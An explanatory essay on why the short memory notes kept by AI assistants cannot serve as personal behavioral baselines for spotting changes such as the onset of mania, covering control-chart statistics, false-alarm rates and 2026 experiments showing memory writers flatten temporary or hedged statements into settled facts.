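# Why Summarized Assistant Memories Make Poor Behavioral Baselines

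## What assistants remember and what a behavioral baseline is

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. They do this mostly through assistant memory, the short notes about a user that an assistant writes from conversations and reads in later ones. One stored note, such as "The user works at a bakery", is a memory entry. Memory spares people from explaining their job or their allergies in every new chat. To notice when a user no longer behaves as usual, for instance at the start of a manic episode, an assistant would need a behavioral baseline, which is a record of how one person usually behaves, with both the typical level and the usual spread around it. Memory entries build up over months, but a list of facts about someone is a different kind of record from a baseline.

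Suppose an assistant's memory of a user reads "works as a nurse, is learning Spanish, often writes late at night", and next week she becomes manic. *Mania*, a clinical reference entry by Lenihan, Ruble and Jamison, defines mania as a distinct period of abnormally elevated, expansive or irritable mood with increased energy, lasting at least a week unless the person needs hospital care sooner. The signs it lists include a reduced need for sleep, rapid speech that is hard to interrupt, racing thoughts and risky spending. Some of these could show in a chat window. The nurse might write at 4 a.m. on nights when she would normally be asleep, send sixty messages where she used to send ten, and jump from Spanish verbs to a plan for a chain of language schools.

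Every item in the assistant's memory of her remains true that week. She is a nurse, she is learning Spanish, harder than ever, and she often writes late at night. The last item makes matters slightly worse, because it could innocently explain the 4 a.m. messages. "Often writes late at night" could mean two nights a week or six, until midnight or until dawn.

Memory could still help here if she told the assistant that she had quit the hospital or emptied her savings account. A good memory writer (the model or processing step that turns conversation into memory entries) would probably record that, and the entry would matter. But this depends on her telling the assistant, and people who mention leaving a job seldom mention that their messages have become longer and more frequent.

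### Transcripts, memory and account data

The company behind the nurse's assistant probably holds far more about her than one line. It may have the transcript, which is the word-for-word text of her past conversations, including the time of each message. It has the assistant memory made from those conversations. It may also have account data, the technical record of how she uses the service, such as login times, time zone and device type. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), for example, lists dates and times of access separately from the content of chats.

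Providers usually keep transcripts until the user deletes them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says this of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that users control the deletion of Claude chats. Both companies normally erase deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal obligations. Memories are stored separately, so deleting a chat does not remove a saved memory that came from it, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*

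Unless the nurse deletes her chats or uses a temporary mode, the provider's servers still hold the transcripts from which a baseline could be built. But usually nobody has made a behavioral record from them. To make one, somebody would have to use software to count her messages, measure their length, log their hours and sort their topics, and then keep the results. Such measures of how, when and about what a person writes are called behavioral signals. When they are stored as dated numbers, such as one value a week, they form a feature series.

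The nurse's series of late-night message counts might run 11, 9, 12, 10 and then 58, a jump anyone could see without reading her messages. Account data could supply part of such a series, since login times show when she is awake, but it doesn't include her writing style or the subjects she discusses.

### How software writes a memory

Products differ in the details but follow much the same general steps. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares memory designs for large language models, the kind of AI behind these assistants, and divides the work into extraction, management, storage and retrieval. That is, the software selects something from a conversation, rewrites it as a note, merges it with similar notes, updates it when circumstances change, and puts it into a later prompt, the text a model receives before it answers.

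Suppose the nurse opens a chat at 1:40 a.m. She types in lower case, without punctuation, that she has just come off a double shift, cannot sleep and wants ten minutes of verb practice. The memory writer first selects what to keep. *DyadMem* (2026), *JustMem* (2026) and other research designs give a model written criteria for this, and the *JustMem* instruction is to extract "durable, answer-bearing information" from each session. Her job and her Spanish easily qualify. The memory writer then rewrites what it selected into a statement that makes sense without the conversation, such as "The user is learning Spanish." The design may also attach a date to the note. The note does not include the lower case, the missing punctuation or the ten minutes.

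Merging records removes more detail. Memory systems condense repeated records into summaries to cut redundancy, as Wu and colleagues describe, and this makes sense for a memory that has to stay short. Once the summary includes the fact that a user often writes late at night, her fortieth late-night conversation adds nothing to it. But the conversation still matters for a baseline, because only the full run of forty shows how much her hours vary from week to week.

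The merging instruction in *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) is stricter about tone. It requires "Facts only: no emotional adjectives" and also bans personality claims and speculation. Few people would want an assistant to label them "irritable", but the rule means that a month of growing irritability can go unrecorded in the merged notes unless the user talks about it. The instruction also requires exact counts and dates for facts from the dialogue, such as how many times the nurse mentions visiting her sister. It does not require a count of her messages, which would be closer to a baseline.

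Memory software may also overwrite old facts. When the nurse passes her exam, it may replace "is learning Spanish" with "speaks Spanish". This improves the assistant's answers, since she would find it annoying to keep being offered beginner's exercises. But anyone trying to detect change needs both the old and new values, with dates.

At the last step, the software picks the entries that seem relevant to the nurse's current question and adds them to the prompt. *Thinking Ahead* (Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows how far this can remove the assistant from the original conversations. The system keeps dated conversation logs, but a model uses them only to extract short "memory facts", which are stored separately. When a question comes in, the system searches only the facts. Each fact has a frequency count and a list of the sessions it came from, which preserves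 some evidence of repetition, but there is no count for a habit that no fact describes.

Habits can get into memory, though. The extraction rules of *DyadMem* require recurring habits and ways of phrasing to go into the user's profile, even when they come up only in passing. A rule like that could have put "often writes late at night" into the nurse's memory, but only as a sentence, with no figure for the level or the spread. Wu and colleagues also describe designs that archive raw messages with their timestamps instead of rewriting them. Those archives keep everything a baseline would need, but they are closer to transcripts than to notes.

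Memory works this way because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and because engineers design memory to make answers more helpful. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a description of ChatGPT's memory, lists three goals: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences and staying current as time passes. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* refers to "everyday context that helps it work with you". Those goals suit a nurse who wants to practise the subjunctive, but a memory that meets them very well can still give almost no help in noticing that she has changed.

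### Level, spread, state and trait

The spread in a baseline matters as much as the average. Suppose the nurse and her brother each average ten late-night messages a week, but her weekly count ranges from eight to twelve and his from zero to thirty. A week with twenty-five messages would be far outside her normal range but unremarkable for him. An entry that gave only their averages would make them look identical.

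Even level and spread can describe behavior too crudely. If the hospital moved the nurse to rotating shifts, she might write around 11 p.m. after day shifts and around 9 a.m. after night shifts. Her average hour would then be 4 p.m., when she is either at work or asleep. Personality psychologists have the same problem. *Relating Neuroticism to Emotional Exhaustion* explains that an average does not capture the whole range of someone's day-to-day behavior. One proposed remedy is to describe a person by the entire distribution of their momentary states.

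A state is a passing condition, such as grief or mania, and a trait is a lasting characteristic. Anxiety is a trait in people who are anxious by temperament, but almost anyone can experience it as a state for an hour before a driving test. The two are easy to confuse in a single measurement. *Moving From Bilingual Traits to States* points out that two people with the same anxious temperament can get different scores on the same test because one of them had a worse day before it.

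Traits and states also overlap. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* describes a view of traits as patterns in how people tend to behave across situations. An extravert, for example, is outgoing more often than an introvert when the occasion arises, but not at every moment. On this view, establishing a trait takes many observations, because a single one, however accurate, could reflect either a trait or a passing state.

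A memory entry tends not to show whether it describes a lasting habit or a temporary change. "Often writes late at night" is in the present tense and has no end date, so it might summarize a habit of twenty years or three bad weeks in March when the user could not sleep. A model that reads the entry in October cannot tell which, and will probably treat it as a lasting fact about the user.

The other distinction is between within-person change, where someone departs from their own usual behavior, and between-person differences, where people differ in their usual behavior. *Types of variation* (Schuurman, 2025) illustrates both with children's reading. A child typically reads better after moving from a noisy place to a quiet one, which is a within-person change. Children who generally read well have, on average, more books at home than children who generally read poorly, which is a between-person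 difference.

A common mistake is to use a comparison between people to answer a question about change within one person, or the reverse. Lundh (2023) retells an example about typing in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*. Across a group of typists, the faster ones are likely to make fewer errors because they are more skilled. But any one typist who speeds up is likely to make more errors, because skill does not rise along with speed from one minute to the next. Someone who had only the group comparison would advise a struggling typist to type faster. Similarly, even if people who write to an assistant at night were, on average, as well as everyone else, that would not show what it means when a particular person starts writing at night.

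### Why the comparison has to be personal

When the nurse sends a four-word message with no greeting at 3 a.m., it means that her shift has ended. Another user, a retired teacher, has for two years written after breakfast, in full paragraphs, with a "please" and a "thank you". The same message at the same hour would be worth a second look if it came from the teacher, because the two users' histories differ.

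A single rule for all users produces either false alarms or missed cases. If it flags any terse message sent in the small hours, it will flag night workers, new parents and insomniacs all year round. A rule loose enough to ignore those people will also miss the teacher's message. It might miss the nurse's manic week too, since some users in a very large population will routinely send sixty messages a night.

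Psychiatric definitions of mania and hypomania compare a person with their own usual behavior. Lenihan and colleagues write that mania must be a "noticeable change from usual behavior", and that a person with hypomania, the milder form, is noticeably different from their own baseline. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* lists being "more talkative than usual" among its criteria. To apply that criterion, a clinician has to know how talkative the person usually is.

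A baseline is useful when no single message is alarming and the only sign is that a person has stopped writing the way they usually do. It isn't needed to recognize a message that sets out a plan for suicide, which is alarming from anyone. A departure from baseline is also not a diagnosis, since the teacher may simply be jet-lagged or up at night with a new grandchild.

Whether an assistant could or should handle such cases depends on three questions. What information about a person's behavior do memory writers lose when they turn conversations into notes? What kinds of signal, how many months of data and how much tolerance for false alarms does it take to detect a change in one person? And if a provider kept the necessary signals, would it be running a system that monitors the nurse, whether or not she ever falls ill?

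## What detecting change in one person requires

Suppose the nurse usually sends 6% of her messages between midnight and 5 a.m., and this week she sends 18%. To judge whether 18% is unusual for her, software needs her average and how much her share usually varies from week to week. It also needs the number of weeks behind those figures, since an average of three weeks could easily be wrong. The weeks need dates so somebody can leave out the month she had flu or notice that most of the record is from before she took the job.

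The record also has to mark gaps. If she sends no messages for a week, she might be on holiday or too ill to type, so that week should not be recorded as one with no late messages. In *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes*, Vazquez-Montes, Stevens and colleagues (2018) followed the weekly mood scores of people with bipolar disorder. On average, 21% of the mania scores were missing. They point out that patients with severe symptoms are less likely to respond, so a gap can be a sign of illness.

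The number of messages each week matters too. If the nurse sent only 11 messages this week, two late ones make up 18%. For someone whose true rate is 6%, chance alone typically moves the weekly share by about 7 points with 11 messages and by less than 2 points with 200. People also send messages in bursts, which makes the share vary even more.

### Testing a week against someone's own past

A standard way to compare one new value with a short run of old ones is

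z = (x − mean) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

In this formula, x is the new value, n is the number of past values, and mean and s are their average and standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one week's value and the average. The 1 under the square root represents the ordinary variation of the new week, and the 1/n represents the error in the average, which shrinks as n grows. The square root is 1.41 with one past week and 1.04 with twelve.

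The nurse has twelve past weeks with an average of 6% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Her 18% gives z = 12 / (4 × 1.04), or about 2.9. Because twelve weeks give only a rough estimate of the spread, this value should be compared with a t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. If her habits had not changed, she would be this far above or below her average about one week in 67. The normal distribution would give one week in 250, which overstates the evidence for a change.

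Neuropsychologists use the same calculation to compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. For the nurse, her own past weeks take the place of that group. Crawford and Garthwaite (2012), in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, examined five such methods based on the t distribution. Three were the same method in different forms, and it produced far too many false positives. The calculation used here and an equivalent one kept false positives at the intended rate.

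Her brother also averages 6%, but his standard deviation is 10 points. In ten of his last twelve weeks he wrote little or nothing after midnight, and in the other two, when he had deadlines, the shares were 24% and 30%. If he reaches 18% this week, z is only about 1.2, and he could expect a week at least that unusual about one time in four. That figure is rough, because his weeks don't follow a bell curve and a share cannot fall below zero. But a cruder check also suggests that 18% is not unusual for him, since two of his last twelve weeks were higher.

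The note "often writes late at night" fits both people, but the same 18% may be a warning sign for her and is normal variation for him.

Laboratory medicine also uses this test in reverse, to calculate the range in which a person's next result should fall. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* (Coskun, 2024) gives the formula for this range, called a personal reference interval: the person's average ± k × √((n + 1)/n) × the spread. The square root is the same as before. For fewer than 30 results, k comes from the t distribution and rises steeply as the number of results gets very small. The table applies the formula to the nurse, to her brother, and to the nurse if she had opened her account only a month ago.

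| | Weeks of data | Average | Standard deviation | z for a share of 18% | Top of the usual range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 12 | 6% | 4 points | 2.9 | 15% |
| Brother | 12 | 6% | 10 points | 1.2 | 29% |
| Nurse, new account | 4 | 6% | 4 points | 2.7 | 20% |

With four weeks of data her z hardly falls, but the range widens so much that 18% is inside it.

### When a personal baseline beats a population norm

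Doctors usually read a blood test against a population reference interval, the range that covers the middle 95% of healthy people. A laboratory needs samples from at least 120 people to set one in the usual way. Coskun argues that a patient's own results, typically ten or fewer, are often a more reliable guide for that patient, provided the patient was in a steady state when they were taken. *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring*, a paper on eye scans, describes how the population range can mislead, since a result can change a great deal for the patient while staying inside the range, or be stable outside it.

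Healthy people differ from one another in lasting ways. In *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2023) found that a typical healthy adult's levels on nine standard blood count measures were enough to tell that person apart from 98% of other people.

A personal baseline is more useful for some measurements than for others. The index of individuality divides the usual variation within a person by the variation between people. *The Future of Tumor Markers* treats a value below 0.6 as marked individuality, meaning that a personal baseline will reveal changes that the population range misses. Above 1.4, individuality is low and the population range works nearly as well. Some veterinary laboratories now invert the ratio, as *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* explains, so a high number there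 means high individuality.

If users' average late-night shares have a standard deviation of 10 points around a population average of 10%, and each user's weekly share varies by 4 points, the index is 0.4. A population range would run up to about 31%, so the nurse's 18% would look normal, even though her own range stops at 15%. If instead the users' averages had a standard deviation of only 5 points and each user's weekly share varied by 10, the index would be 2, and knowing her history would help much less. A provider would have to work out the index separately for each signal. It is probably low for punctuation habits and may well be higher for topics, which follow whatever is going on in someone's life.

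A system can also blend a user's own average with everyone else's, which gives the best estimate of the user's true average. A standard formula gives the user's own average a weight of 1 / (1 + I²/n), where I is the index and n is the number of weeks of data. When the index is 0.4, one week of the nurse's own data gets 86% of the weight. When it is 2, one week gets 20% and twelve weeks get 75%. Coskun also considers population data useful for preventing extreme personal ranges.

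Sometimes there is only one earlier result. For this, laboratories use the reference change value, the smallest difference between two results from the same person that chance would seldom produce:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the variation added by the measurement itself, and CV_I is the usual variation within a person, both as percentages of the level. Z depends on the chosen confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. The formula includes √2 because both results vary, and this is the value of √(1 + 1/n) when n is 1. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* gives the example of creatinine, a waste product measured to check the kidneys. The measurement varies by 2.5% and a person's level by 4.7%. At 99% confidence, where Z is 2.58, the reference change value is 19%, and a smaller difference could easily be ordinary variation.

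The weakness of this method is its assumption, stated in *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results*, that everyone has the same within-person variation. *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules* describes both the usual level and the variation around it as individual. Suppose an assistant used a standard deviation of 7 points for both the nurse and her brother. At 95% confidence, a change between two weeks would have to exceed 19 points to count. The assistant would miss her rise from 6% to 18% and flag his routine rise from zero in a quiet week to 24% in a deadline week.

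### Weeks that resemble each other and changes that come slowly

The test also assumes that each week is independent of the one before. But neighboring weeks tend to be similar, because a work rota, a cold or a new relationship usually lasts longer than seven days. This similarity is called autocorrelation, and ρ is the correlation between one week and the next. By a common approximation, n weeks of data are equivalent to n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent weeks.

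If ρ is 0.5, the nurse's twelve weeks count as 12 × 0.5 / 1.5, or four, independent weeks. That puts her closer to the new account in the table, where 18% was within the usual range. This correction is rough and strictly applies only to the average, but ignoring autocorrelation makes a baseline look more certain than it is. Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022), in *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, suggest either pooling observations into daily averages, which reduces the problem, or modeling the autocorrelation and removing it before the test.

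A weekly test can also miss a small but lasting change. If the nurse's late-night share settled at 10%, z would be about 1 every week and no single week would look odd. Control charts, which engineers developed to monitor factory machines, can catch such changes. Smit and colleagues compare a machine that fills water bottles with a person whose mood a researcher is tracking. Both vary a little when nothing is wrong. A first phase of data establishes that normal variation and sets limits, and in a second phase the software checks new data against those limits.

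The simplest kind, a Shewhart chart, compares each new value with the limits. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up how far each week exceeds the average, after subtracting a small allowance, and goes back to zero if the total turns negative. With an allowance of 2 points, every week at 10% would add 2 points to the nurse's total, and the alarm would sound once the total passed a set limit. An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent weeks more weight than old ones:

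EWMA this week = λ × this week's value + (1 − λ) × EWMA last week

The constant λ is usually between 0.05 and 0.25, and lower values are better for detecting small changes. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, set it to 0.1 and chose a limit that would give one false alarm per 370 observations on average. With those settings, the nurse's limit would be about 8.2%. If she wrote exactly 10% of her messages late every week, the moving average would pass the limit in the eighth week. If she wrote 18% late every week, it would take two weeks. A chart like this is better suited to depression that develops slowly than to mania, which can do a lot of harm in two weeks.

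In simulations that Smit and colleagues cite, the EWMA performed considerably better than the Shewhart chart, while CUSUM did about as well as the EWMA but is harder to set up. Reducing false alarms need not delay detection much. In one of their simulated examples, increasing the average gap between false alarms from 100 observations to 1,000 delayed detection of a one-standard-deviation change by only three observations.

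Results from real patients are less encouraging. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues applied Shewhart's rules to the weekly scores of 146 people with bipolar disorder, using eight weeks without an episode to set the limits. The charts raised an alarm in the four weeks before 16 of 53 manic episodes (30%). They raised 439 alarms in all, and an episode followed only 29 of them (7%) within four weeks. The researchers suspect that autocorrelation may have caused some of the false alarms.

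Limits based on each patient's own scores did no better than limits shared by everyone. They caught 28% of manic episodes, with a positive predictive value of 4%, and a longer baseline of 20 weeks didn't reverse the result. But the mania questionnaire already asks people to compare themselves with their own past, such as whether they feel happier or talk more *than usual*. The study also defined an episode as a score of 10 or more for everybody, which favors shared limits. Neither is true of a count of late-night messages. Personal limits therefore need to be tested for each signal, and this result doesn't rule them out for writing or timing.

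A baseline also has to come from a period when the person was well. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, the participants were already reducing their antidepressants while the researchers collected baseline data. If someone's restlessness was rising by then, the chart would be less sensitive to a further rise. Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, avoided this by starting each patient's 28-day baseline only after clinicians had confirmed a stable phase. An assistant has no clinician to confirm that a user is well, and some people may start using an assistant because they are having a bad month.

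If software recalculates a baseline every week from the latest twelve weeks, the baseline stays current but absorbs a slow decline. Suppose the retired teacher, who writes in full paragraphs, averages 120 words a message with a standard deviation of 15, and then begins to lose three words a week. Each new week is only about 20 words below the average of the previous twelve, and the decline also increases the standard deviation, so z stays near −1. After six months the teacher is down to about 42 words and the software has not raised an alarm. With a fixed baseline from before the decline, it would have raised one in about the twelfth week.

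Fixed baselines have the opposite fault. If the nurse moves to permanent night shifts, a fixed baseline will raise an alarm every week until somebody resets it. One remedy is to keep an old baseline alongside the current one, but memory software that overwrites old entries cannot do this.

Limits can also account for circumstances. People's negative feelings are on average somewhat lower at weekends and higher after something bad has happened, but a standard chart applies the same limits to every day. Schreuder and colleagues tested two corrections on simulated mood ratings. One compares each day only with baseline days of the same kind, such as weekends without a bad event. The other estimates the usual effect of weekends and bad events and subtracts it. Both raised correct alarms up to about 16 observations earlier than the standard chart, without more false alarms, and the gain was largest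 when circumstances had strong effects.

For the nurse, this would mean comparing weeks of night shifts with other weeks of night shifts. An ordinary memory entry such as "works rotating shifts" could help here, because a table of message times lacks that kind of fact.

### Why averages over groups need not describe one person

A provider with many millions of users could skip personal baselines by finding which behaviors are associated with illness across all its users and applying the result to each of them. Psychologists have argued for two decades about when findings about a group hold for each person in it.

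They use the term ergodicity, which the psychologist Peter Molenaar borrowed from thermodynamics. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) explains that findings about a population carry over to each member if the process is stationary, meaning that its average, spread and other statistical properties stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning that these properties are the same for everyone. *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (Molenaar and Campbell) concludes that we can learn about an individual from analyses of differences between people only in the rare cases that meet such conditions. The nurse and her brother don't meet the homogeneity condition because their spreads differ.

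Findings about a group and findings about its members can point in opposite directions, as with the typists who make more errors when they speed up. In an invented example from Hamaker and Schuurman, each person feels less anxious after a drink, but people who drink more are more anxious than people who drink less.

Real data show similar mismatches. In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) reanalyzed six datasets containing repeated ratings or physiological measurements from each person. In one, 78 people with and without anxiety or depression answered questions four times a day for 30 days. The researchers correlated pairs of measures across people at one moment, then within each person over time. The average correlations were fairly similar, but they varied two to four times as much from person to person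 as from one group snapshot to another.

Lundh, summarizing that work, gives the example of fear and avoidance. People with more fear always avoided more than people with less, but some individuals showed no link between their own fear and avoidance, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a similar case with the stress hormone cortisol. People with mood disorders have higher average cortisol levels, but when researchers followed 30 individuals, the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

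The same problem affects software that estimates symptoms from language. A model can be very good at identifying which people have worse symptoms in general but much weaker at detecting when one person's symptoms get worse. In *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, V Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured correlations of .96 for the first task and .30 for the second.

A rise in late-night writing to an assistant might accompany mania across users as a whole and still be a poor indicator of it in a particular user. Someone who goes out every night when manic may write to the assistant less. A personal baseline can show that the nurse has departed from her habits, but to learn what such a departure means for her, the system would need records of several earlier episodes, and most users have none. Without those records, the system can only guess from group findings what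 the change might mean for her.

### False alarms among a million users

Even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI says these are initial estimates that may change materially. They count only people whose messages showed such signs, so they are little help in estimating how many others had changed in ways that only a baseline would reveal.

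A detector with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 0.07% of a million weekly users are real cases, it catches 490 of those 700 people and also flags about 50,000 others. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is just under 1%, or about 100 false alarms for every correct one. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

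For half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.95%. For the nurse, a limit that strict would be about 24%, so her week at 18% would not trigger an alarm. In practice, a stricter limit also misses more real cases. A higher base rate helps much more. If 5% of the people in a program for bipolar disorder were ill in a given week, the original detector would have a positive predictive value of 42%. A real detector can fall far short of that; Vazquez-Montes and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 7% among such patients.

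Adding signals can help or hurt. A system that checked twenty independent signals, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and acted on any one of them would flag 64% of stable users every week. Requiring two independent detectors to agree would cut false alarms from 50,000 to about 2,500 and raise the positive predictive value to 12%, but the system would find only 343 of the 700 people. The real gain would be smaller because signals are seldom independent. For example, a student may write more messages, and write them later, on the night before a deadline, which could set off both detectors at once.

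False alarms also add up over time. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of stable users each week will flag about 41% of them at least once within a year, if the weeks are independent (1 − 0.99⁵² = 0.41). If the same users tend to be flagged repeatedly, the total number of false alarms stays the same but fewer people receive them.

Whether this is too many false alarms depends on how people respond to an alarm. Smit and colleagues advise choosing the limits by how much effort a response takes, since checking on a patient may take a therapist more effort than checking a machine takes a mechanic. When checking is easy, more false alarms are acceptable in return for earlier detection. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues suggest that even their high rate of false alarms may be worth accepting because a severe episode does so much harm.

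An assistant could respond in a way that does very little harm if it is wrong. It might ask the nurse how she has been sleeping and be a little less enthusiastic about the chain of language schools, which might help if she is becoming manic. The hundred or so people who get the same treatment by mistake lose very little, and many of them would never notice. On this view, a positive predictive value of 1% is acceptable for a gentler answer, but it is a very strong reason not to call an ambulance, lock an account or message somebody's sister.

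The argument is sound but incomplete, because gentle answers have some drawbacks. Someone repairing a server at 3 a.m. wants help with the repair and may find a question about sleep patronizing, especially the fourth time. It also isn't always obvious which answer is better. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's responses to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

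## Experiments on what is lost when a model writes a memory

Software can compare the nurse's week only with the part of her past that it has kept. If that is her assistant memory, the comparison depends on how the memory writer recorded what she said. In 2026, researchers ran several experiments to test what is lost in this step. They wrote the conversations themselves, so they knew what was in them, then had a memory writer process them and checked what the notes still contained.

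### Temporary situations that turn into settled facts

The most tightly controlled experiment changes only the form of a verb. "I am working at Corvida" suggests a job that may be temporary, while "I work at Corvida" presents it as settled. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) introduces LAPSE, a benchmark built from matched pairs like this one. The pairs cover eight kinds of fact, including jobs, lodgings, cars, classes and house guests, and each pair keeps the date, the main verb and the rest of the conversation the same. In the main test, the user mentions the fact as a quick life update, asks for podcast recommendations and then asks the model to write memory notes for future sessions. The researchers call it flattening when the model turns "am working" into "works".

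Three models, chosen before any data was collected, often changed the temporary "is working" to the settled "works" while keeping "works" in the paired version. DeepSeek V4 Flash did this in 87 of 128 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 71 of 128, and GLM-5.2 in 52 of 125, for a total of 210 of 381 pairs (55%). None of them changed "works" to "is working". Eight more models showed the same one-way pattern. Across all 11, 722 pairs showed the first error and none showed the reverse.

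Software scored the notes by matching their wording. On a sample of 64 notes, it agreed with one human reader on 60 and with another on 58. After that check, the researchers stopped counting a note as a loss if it kept the temporary verb but added "currently". Under the original rule, the result for the three main writers would have been 244 to 0.

The rate of flattening depended heavily on the subject, so no single percentage can describe how much a memory writer loses. DeepSeek V4 Flash flattened all 16 statements about lodgings and GPT-5.6 Luna flattened none of them, while all three writers rarely flattened statements about projects or house guests.

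Panthi and colleagues also tested three memory systems that developers can add to an assistant. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the writer, mem0 flattened 49 of 128 temporary statements (38%), Graphiti 47 of the 95 it stored (49%) and Letta 62 of 90 (69%). In the same setup, mem0 dropped phrases that mark a fact as temporary even more often. It removed "at the moment" from 104 of 128 notes (81%) and "for now" from 91 of another 128 (71%), and in most of these only a date remained. A later model can use the date to judge how old a fact is, but can't tell from it that the user described the fact as temporary. The choice of writer mattered here too, since mem0 flattened only 15 of 128 statements with Gemini 3 Flash.

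Of Graphiti's 47 flattened notes, 40 were identical to the notes it wrote from the settled versions, so no later model could tell those apart. If the same thing happened to "I'm sleeping badly" and "I sleep badly", two weeks of bad sleep and a lifelong trait would produce the same memory entry. However, LAPSE has no statements about sleep or mood, and the rates for other subjects vary too much to predict what would happen to statements about either.

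The effect was smaller in language that the researchers had not written. They gave the three main writers 104 statements about people's circumstances, taken from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and two older memory benchmarks. Each writer flattened 5 to 9 of the 27 to 29 plain "I am doing" statements it stored, and 12 to 14 of the 26 or 27 "I have been doing" statements. When the user gave a duration, the writers lost it or its equivalent in only 4 to 8 of about 45 cases. The researchers found these statements with a keyword search, so the figures don't show how often deployed assistants make the error.

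An obvious remedy is to tell the model to preserve tense when it writes a memory. Panthi and colleagues tried this on seven models, with an instruction that also asked for absolute dates and banned the word "currently". The table gives the share of temporary statements that each model flattened.

| Memory writer | Ordinary instruction | Told to preserve tense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55% | 0% |
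| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68% | 52% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 57% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39% | 42% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 59% | 100% |

The instruction completely solved the problem for two models and made it much worse for one. A developer would have to test it on the model that writes the memories, and again whenever that model changes.

Storing the user's own words worked better. In an exploratory test, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote notes on 120 facts, once as free text and once as a record with four fields: the user's exact words, a short version of the fact, its grammatical form and the date. The free text flattened 99 of the 120 temporary statements, while the records kept the user's sentence every time.

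The researchers then showed the notes to GLM-5.2, which could either act on a remembered fact or check it with the user first. With free text, it acted on only the settled version in 23 pairs and only the temporary version in 19, so it barely distinguished between them. With records, the split was 113 to 18. For Gemini 3 Flash, the split was 11 to 10 with free text and 45 to 3 with records. Not every model treats a temporary verb as a reason to check. In a related test, Kimi K2.6 acted somewhat more readily on "is working" than on "works". Still, the record stores a small piece of the transcript, so the later model has the evidence available.

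### Lost doubts, reversals and outdated facts

Memory writers also remove doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, five phrasings of a casual remark that Alice had become an administrator. Both products stored her new status as a plain fact every time, while a comparison system that stored each message word for word never did. The choice of writing model made little difference, since mem0 dropped the doubt in at least four of the five cases with each of four models.

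A third product, Zep, did better with "probably", which it never turned into a flat fact in 12 attempts. But it stated 11 of 12 rumors and all 12 claims attributed to someone else as facts, although it kept the original message alongside. A prompt telling the memory writer to preserve the speaker's degree of certainty helped, but some hedges still disappeared. Kwon's cases are few and invented, and none is about health. The same rewriting would do real damage in memories about health, because "I might be a bit low, I don't know" is much weaker evidence of depression than "The user is depressed".

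The spread in a baseline comes from behavior that goes up and down, and one benchmark tests something close to this. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a set of 541 cases about 40 invented people whose memories conflict even though none of them is false. Some have preferences that depend on the situation, and others have records that disagree. In 121 cases a habit keeps reversing, such as a sleep schedule that someone fixes, lets slip and fixes again.

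The researchers turned the memories into dialogues, about 65 sessions per person, and ran them through four memory systems. They checked whether the retrieved memories still showed the whole conflict. Letta's did in 91.7% of cases, Mem0's in 69.1%, A-mem's in 47.0% and MemOS's in 46.2%. In many of the failures, the system kept the topic but lost what connected the facts. For example, it might return the latest sleep schedule without the earlier ones that had collapsed. Letta did best here but flattened the most verbs in LAPSE. The setups differed, but a system that preserves one kind of information may still lose another.

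Even complete memories did not solve the problem of habits that reverse. When Yang and colleagues gave five models every relevant memory, answers about these habits averaged between 10 and 11 points out of 20, compared with about 15 for preferences that depend on the situation. The models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for recounting the history accurately, but about 1 or less out of 4 for matching their confidence to the evidence, because they gave advice as if the latest phase would last and did not account for how much the person varies.

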